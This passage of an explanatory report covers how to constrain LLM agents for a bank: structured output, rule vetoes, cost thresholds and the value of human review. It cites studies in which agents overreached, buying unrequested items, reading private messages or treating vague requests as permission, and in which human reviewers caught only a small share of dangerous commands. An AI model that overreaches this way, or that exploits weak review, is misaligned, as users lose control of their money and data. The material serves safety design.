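| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 points | −8.7 points |
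| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

For the open Qwen models, most of the loss came from the request for a format, before any mask applied. The newer closed models lost nothing from the request. GPT-5.4 nano did badly under enforcement only in formats other than JSON, and the researchers could test enforcement on Claude and Grok only with JSON. These results don't contradict the proof, because the format in these tests shaped the reasoning as well as the final answer.

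The remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text and constrain only what comes after. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way, either by using a second call to reformat the answer or by having the model think before replying. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines free reasoning and constrained output in a single pass, adding only 5 to 20 tokens.

A bank that uses a small model should take particular care, because its output can be perfectly formatted and still wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema".

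### Sounding natural and letting the customer lead

*Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) found that tight control made a model sound less stiff, contrary to what one might expect. Each of 66 Farsi speakers used one of three therapy chatbots, all built on GPT-4o, for eight days. One chatbot moved through 12 programmed stages, another had the same instructions in a single prompt, and the third had no therapeutic guidance.

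| | Programmed stages | Single prompt | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How natural it felt, out of 5 | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Average length of its messages, in characters | 230 | 409 | 635 |
| Its messages per person | 20.9 | 14.6 | 9.8 |

The staged chatbot wrote shorter messages and took more turns, which probably explains much of its lead. It also had a long-term memory and chose exercises to suit each person, so its lead can't be attributed to the stages alone. Its rules were also fairly loose, because an LLM judged when someone had said enough to move on. The three versions didn't differ significantly in trust, empathy or satisfaction.

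Natural wording doesn't give the user more control, though. *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) describes a voice agent that asks people about their daily routines, with a symbolic task structure beneath the LLM. Participants often remarked on how natural it was, but they also found it narrowly focused on its goal, and it tended to repeat itself when they pushed back. One observed that "humans don't ask things twice". Another, who had already given a fixed schedule, was asked the same question about three times.

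The study didn't include a less constrained version for comparison, so it doesn't show how much freedom the structure took away. The complaint fits the behaviour of callers in the MIMIC experiments, who also resisted a system that always led. Fluent speech may make the rigidity more annoying, since people expect a good talker to listen. A bank's satisfaction scores may not reveal this loss, because pleasant wording alone can raise them. The bank could instead count how often its agent asks for something the customer has already supplied.

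### When does overruling pay?

Suppose a rule would block an action that the model has proposed. Among all such disagreements, let q be the share in which the model's action is right. Blocking a right action costs c_b, and allowing a wrong one costs c_a. The expected costs per disagreement are:

- block every time: q × c_b
- allow every time: (1 − q) × c_a

Blocking is cheaper when q × c_b < (1 − q) × c_a, which rearranges to

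q < c_a / (c_a + c_b)

If a wrong action does 100 units of harm and a needless block does 5, the rule should win unless the model is right in more than 100/105, or about 95%, of their disagreements. If a wrong action does only 10 units of harm, that threshold falls to 10/15, or about 67%.

How much harm a block does depends on what happens next. Making the agent ask one more question adds only a few seconds, so the bank's consent rule has a very high threshold. But if a refusal ends the conversation, it may lose a sale or leave a traveller stranded.

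A rule that helps today can become harmful without anyone changing it. Suppose a rule blocks 1% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones, and the model proposes 10,000 actions. The last two columns show whether the rule is worth keeping at each pair of costs.

| Model right overall | Right actions blocked | Wrong actions blocked | q | Costs 10 and 5 | Costs 100 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 900 | 0.09 | keep | keep |
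| 99% | 99 | 90 | 0.52 | keep | keep |
| 99.9% | 100 | 9 | 0.92 | drop | keep |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.9 | 0.99 | drop | drop |

As the model improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the rule to catch, but the rule still blocks about as many actions needlessly. The calculation assumes that the rule still catches 90% of a better model's mistakes, though the remaining mistakes may be the kind it misses.

The table also shows why the bank has to measure q on disagreements. A model that is right 99% of the time overall is right in only 52% of the cases where this rule conflicts with it. If the bank compared the 99% with the threshold of 0.67, it would drop a rule worth keeping.

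Two experiments described earlier give rough values of q. For Yu and colleagues' guard, q was 57/109, or 0.52, if one "yes" can cover several changes, and 9/109, or 0.08, if it can't. The guard is worth using under either weighting of the two kinds of mistake given above, and the sample probably made the agent look better than it was, since it came from conversations that had ended well. In Zhang, Kweon and Han's test of remembered intentions, q was about 17/22, or 0.77. That is above the threshold of 0.5 that applies if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which fits the lower score under enforcement in that test.

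Research on coding and other long tasks gives mixed evidence on how soon developers' structure stops helping.

- *ReCreate* (2026) compared five human-designed agent programs that all used GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The best solved 147, but at least one of the five solved 184. Five attempts would beat one even if the programs were identical, so only part of that gap comes from their designs.
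- *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that hand-designed workflows still helped weaker models at machine learning tasks, while stronger models did as well or better with a plain coding program.
- *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that procedures written by developers still gave GPT-5.6-sol an advantage.

A bank therefore can't infer from a model's general strength that a particular rule has outlived its use.

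Adjusting a guard until it never blocks a correct action doesn't avoid the trade-off either. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested learned guardrails, which score how suspicious an action looks. At the settings with no false alarms, they missed 75.0% of unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

### Measuring q from the refusals

To estimate q, the bank needs to log each veto with the action the model proposed, the rule that blocked it, the values the rule tested and the conversation up to that point. If the model repeats a refused call, the log should count the whole series as one disagreement, because otherwise a few conversations with many retries would dominate the figures.

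The bank then draws a random sample of the actions each rule blocked and has people judge whether each action would have been right. Complaints are a poor substitute, because most customers don't know what the agent was about to do. The judges should know the rule's purpose as well as its wording, and they should see only what the agent could have known at the time. The sample should include some actions that the rules allowed, so that the judges don't assume every action was suspect. If two judges often disagree about a rule, its wording is probably ambiguous, as the airline's was, and the bank should rewrite it before estimating anything.

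Suppose the judges find that 140 of 200 sampled vetoes blocked a right action. The estimate of q is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.64 to 0.76. The whole interval is below 0.95, so a rule with that threshold, which prevents expensive mistakes, should stay. But the interval includes 0.67, so the sample doesn't settle whether to keep a rule with that threshold. To tell 0.70 from 0.67 reliably, the bank would need more than 700 judged vetoes. It should also repeat the sampling whenever it changes the model, since the old estimate describes the old model's mistakes.

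A veto log records only actions the model proposed, so it misses some losses. A mask hides forbidden actions, a model given the rules might not propose anything that breaks them, and a request that no flow covers triggers no veto. To find these losses, the bank can rerun recorded conversations with a rule switched off and the payment software disconnected, then have the same judges compare the model's next proposal with what the rule had permitted.

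## When should a person settle the disagreement?

When a model proposes an action that a rule forbids, the bank can ask the customer or an employee to decide. Asking takes time, though, and it helps only if the person notices when the proposed action is wrong.

### Act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) treated asking the user as one of three options. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then draft an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

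Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if they don't. The expected value of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

where p is the probability that the user wants help and u is the value of an outcome, from 0 to 1. The other two options have the same formula with their own values, and LookOut chose the option with the highest result. Here is an example with made-up values:

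| | User wants help | User doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |

LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78. These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on other work, so LookOut should be surer before acting. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so LookOut should act at a lower p.

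People know whether they want an appointment, so LookOut could rely on their answer. Reviewing an agent's action is harder because the reviewer may have to spot a mistake.

### How good does the reviewer have to be?

The earlier rule for overruling a model can include asking. Blocking still costs q × c_b per disagreement and allowing costs (1 − q) × c_a, where q is the share of disagreements in which the model is right. Let c_h be the cost of the question and d the share of wrong actions that the person catches. If the person approves every right action, the expected cost of asking is

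c_h + (1 − q) × (1 − d) × c_a

Suppose q is 0.9, c_a is 100, c_b is 5 and c_h is 1. Blocking costs 4.5, allowing costs 10, and asking costs 1 + 10(1 − d). Asking is cheapest only if d is above 0.65. If the person catches half of the wrong actions, asking costs 6, and the bank would do better to let the rule block the action.

The required d changes with q:

| Model right in disagreements | Cost of blocking | Cost of allowing | Asking is cheapest if d is |
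|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 50 | above 0.97 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 10 | above 0.65 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 5 | above 0.25 |
| 98% | 4.90 | 2 | above 0.50 |
| 99% | 4.95 | 1 | never |

Even a careless reviewer is worth asking when blocking and allowing would be about equally harmful, but when one is clearly less harmful, the reviewer has to be very reliable to be worth asking.

Asking is also less attractive if the agent can easily recover from a refusal. If a needless block carries a penalty of only 1 because the agent soon finds another acceptable action, blocking at q = 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.9, which is less than the penalty for the question alone. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic approval mode for Anthropic's coding agent in which a second model, the classifier, checks risky actions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative,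 and it turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### How many mistakes do people catch?

Before that mode existed, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. We can't infer d from this figure, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were right.

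Anthropic measured d directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

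With d at 0.136 and the costs above, asking has a cost of 9.6, which is only slightly less than allowing everything and more than twice the cost of blocking. But Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with real files or money at risk.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an independent study, found a much higher catch rate. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The requests were in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved.

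When every action needed a person's approval, reviewers blocked 59.6% of the overreach but approved only 94.1% of the actions the task required. The assumption that reviewers approve every right action is therefore slightly too generous. With the needless refusals included, the loss in the example would be about 5.3 for asking, compared with 4.5 for blocking.

The result depends on what counts as a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of these people approved, probably because they didn't mind it. If the call is excluded, they blocked 68% of the overreach, and asking would be about as good as blocking.

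Yan's results give little support for the idea that people are more careful when they are asked less often. In a second group, people reviewed only the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven that overreached, and they blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the overreaching actions came back to them, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. But the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up.

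Developers' accounts also suggest that many requests get little attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which carry more risk.

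Developers who review a coding agent's code carefully don't always check its actions carefully before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. So did 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

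Experienced users seem to let an agent work and step in when something looks wrong, rather than approve each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. This approach works for code, which a developer can usually restore, but a bank customer may have no chance to interrupt a transfer before the money leaves.

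### Asking only about likely errors

A system can save its questions for the values most likely to be wrong. Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Mistakes*, did this for dialogue state tracking. They attached a small classifier to a language model and trained the two together. For each slot, the classifier estimates the probability that the user has specified it. The system then compares these estimates with the state that the model has written:

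- If a slot is in the state but its probability is below 0.1, the model may have made it up.
- If a slot is missing but its probability is at least 0.5, the model may have overlooked it.

In one example, a user wants a park in the centre of town, but the model records only "park". The classifier gives the area slot a probability of 0.81, so the system asks the user about the area.

The researchers tested three ways of using the classifier on MultiWOZ 2.4. The table shows joint goal accuracy.

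| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.3% | 65.9% | 62.1% |
| Trained with the classifier | 67.1% | 68.6% | 65.1% |
| Also corrects suspected errors itself | 70.5% | 69.8% | 66.3% |
| Asks a simulated user instead | 70.8% | 70.2% | 66.3% |

Training with the classifier raised accuracy by about 3 points before the system asked any questions. Asking questions added another 1 to 4 points, but the system did almost as well by correcting itself.

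That comparison probably undervalues a real user's knowledge. The "user" was GPT-4o mini reading the same conversation as the tracker, so it had no extra information about the goal. Dey and colleagues therefore consider the result a lower bound for a cooperative user. But a real person may also agree without checking, like the people who didn't correct the wrong values Higgins repeated to them, and the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

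The paper doesn't report how many turns the questions would add. With Llama, the classifier found a possible missing slot in 7.5% of turns, or a little over one turn in every two conversations. A live system might need fewer questions, since it could ask about the same slot once instead of at every turn. But it would also have to ask about slots the model may have made up.

For a bank, the main weakness is that the classifier estimates only whether the customer has given an amount, not whether the recorded amount is right. If the model records $50 instead of $15, the system doesn't ask the customer about it, so the bank would still have to confirm every payment.

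The timing of a question also affects how long a task takes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) calculated when a check would save the most time, accounting for the time a user who finds an error needs to diagnose it, correct it and have the agent redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end, and tasks with those checks took 13.5% less time. The bank could likewise ask which John the customer means before the agent compares fees and delivery times for the wrong one.

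### The customer or an employee?

When the model and the rule disagree, the system should ask the person who knows the answer, which means asking the customer about their goal and an employee about the bank's policy.

| Disagreement | Who can settle it |
|---|---|
| Which John should receive the money? | The customer |
| Did "yes, but what are the fees?" mean yes? | The customer |
| Does an ambiguous policy allow this workaround? | An employee responsible for the policy |
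| Is the customer acting under pressure from a fraudster? | An employee trained to recognise fraud |

Customers are poor judges of whether to waive the bank's rules, since they usually want the outcome that the rule blocks. When a customer has fallen for a "safe account" fraud, d is close to zero for that mistake, even though the same customer would easily spot a wrong recipient. Anthropic's Claude Code similarly lets a company's administrators forbid an action even when a user requests it.

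Asking an employee costs more, because the customer has to wait and the bank has to pay someone to read the conversation. If c_h were 10 instead of 1, asking could not beat blocking in the main example, even if the employee were always right. Employees are therefore better used to prevent rare, expensive mistakes. An employee's ruling on an ambiguous policy can also become a written rule, so the same question doesn't come up again.

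Many questions need information that only the user has. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons Claude Code stopped work. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval for an action in only 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The data don't show whether it asked at the right moments.

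The classifier's mistakes also show where asking the user could help. In an early test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up some code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history, and the user could have settled that by answering one question.

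### Giving people something to check

Older dialogue systems confirmed a specific value, as in "Send $110 to John Abbott?" A customer who wanted to send $100 can compare that amount with what they intended. A developer asked to approve "python3 setup.py" can't make that kind of comparison, because the command doesn't show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this command as an example of an uninformative request. Such requests contributed to the incidents in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed, while 80 reports involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

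People probably catch more mistakes when they see a value they already know, but none of these studies tests this by changing only the wording. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer mistakes than Yan's participants, who saw plain descriptions, but the two groups also differed in their tasks, the mistakes they had to find and the number of requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans and only 3% of its permission requests. Plans are easier to read than commands, but they also give users more to disagree with.

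The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some indirect support. Developers who inspected diffs, which list what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. But people who inspect diffs may simply be more cautious.

Designers are already trying to make requests more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most products show a raw command on one line, which non-technical users typically can't judge. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs a command in an isolated copy of the computer, then reports which files it changed and what it sent over the network. Another language model reviews the report, but a person could read the same kind of report.

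Specific wording isn't enough, since Yan's participants saw the amount and still often approved purchases nobody had asked for. A bank could also ask the customer to choose between John Abbott and John Mwangi, a question they can't answer with a reflexive "yes". To test whether this helps, the bank could copy Anthropic's method with a simulated payment. It would change the recipient just before the confirmation, show some testers a yes-or-no question and others a choice of names, and count how many in each group send the money to the wrong John.
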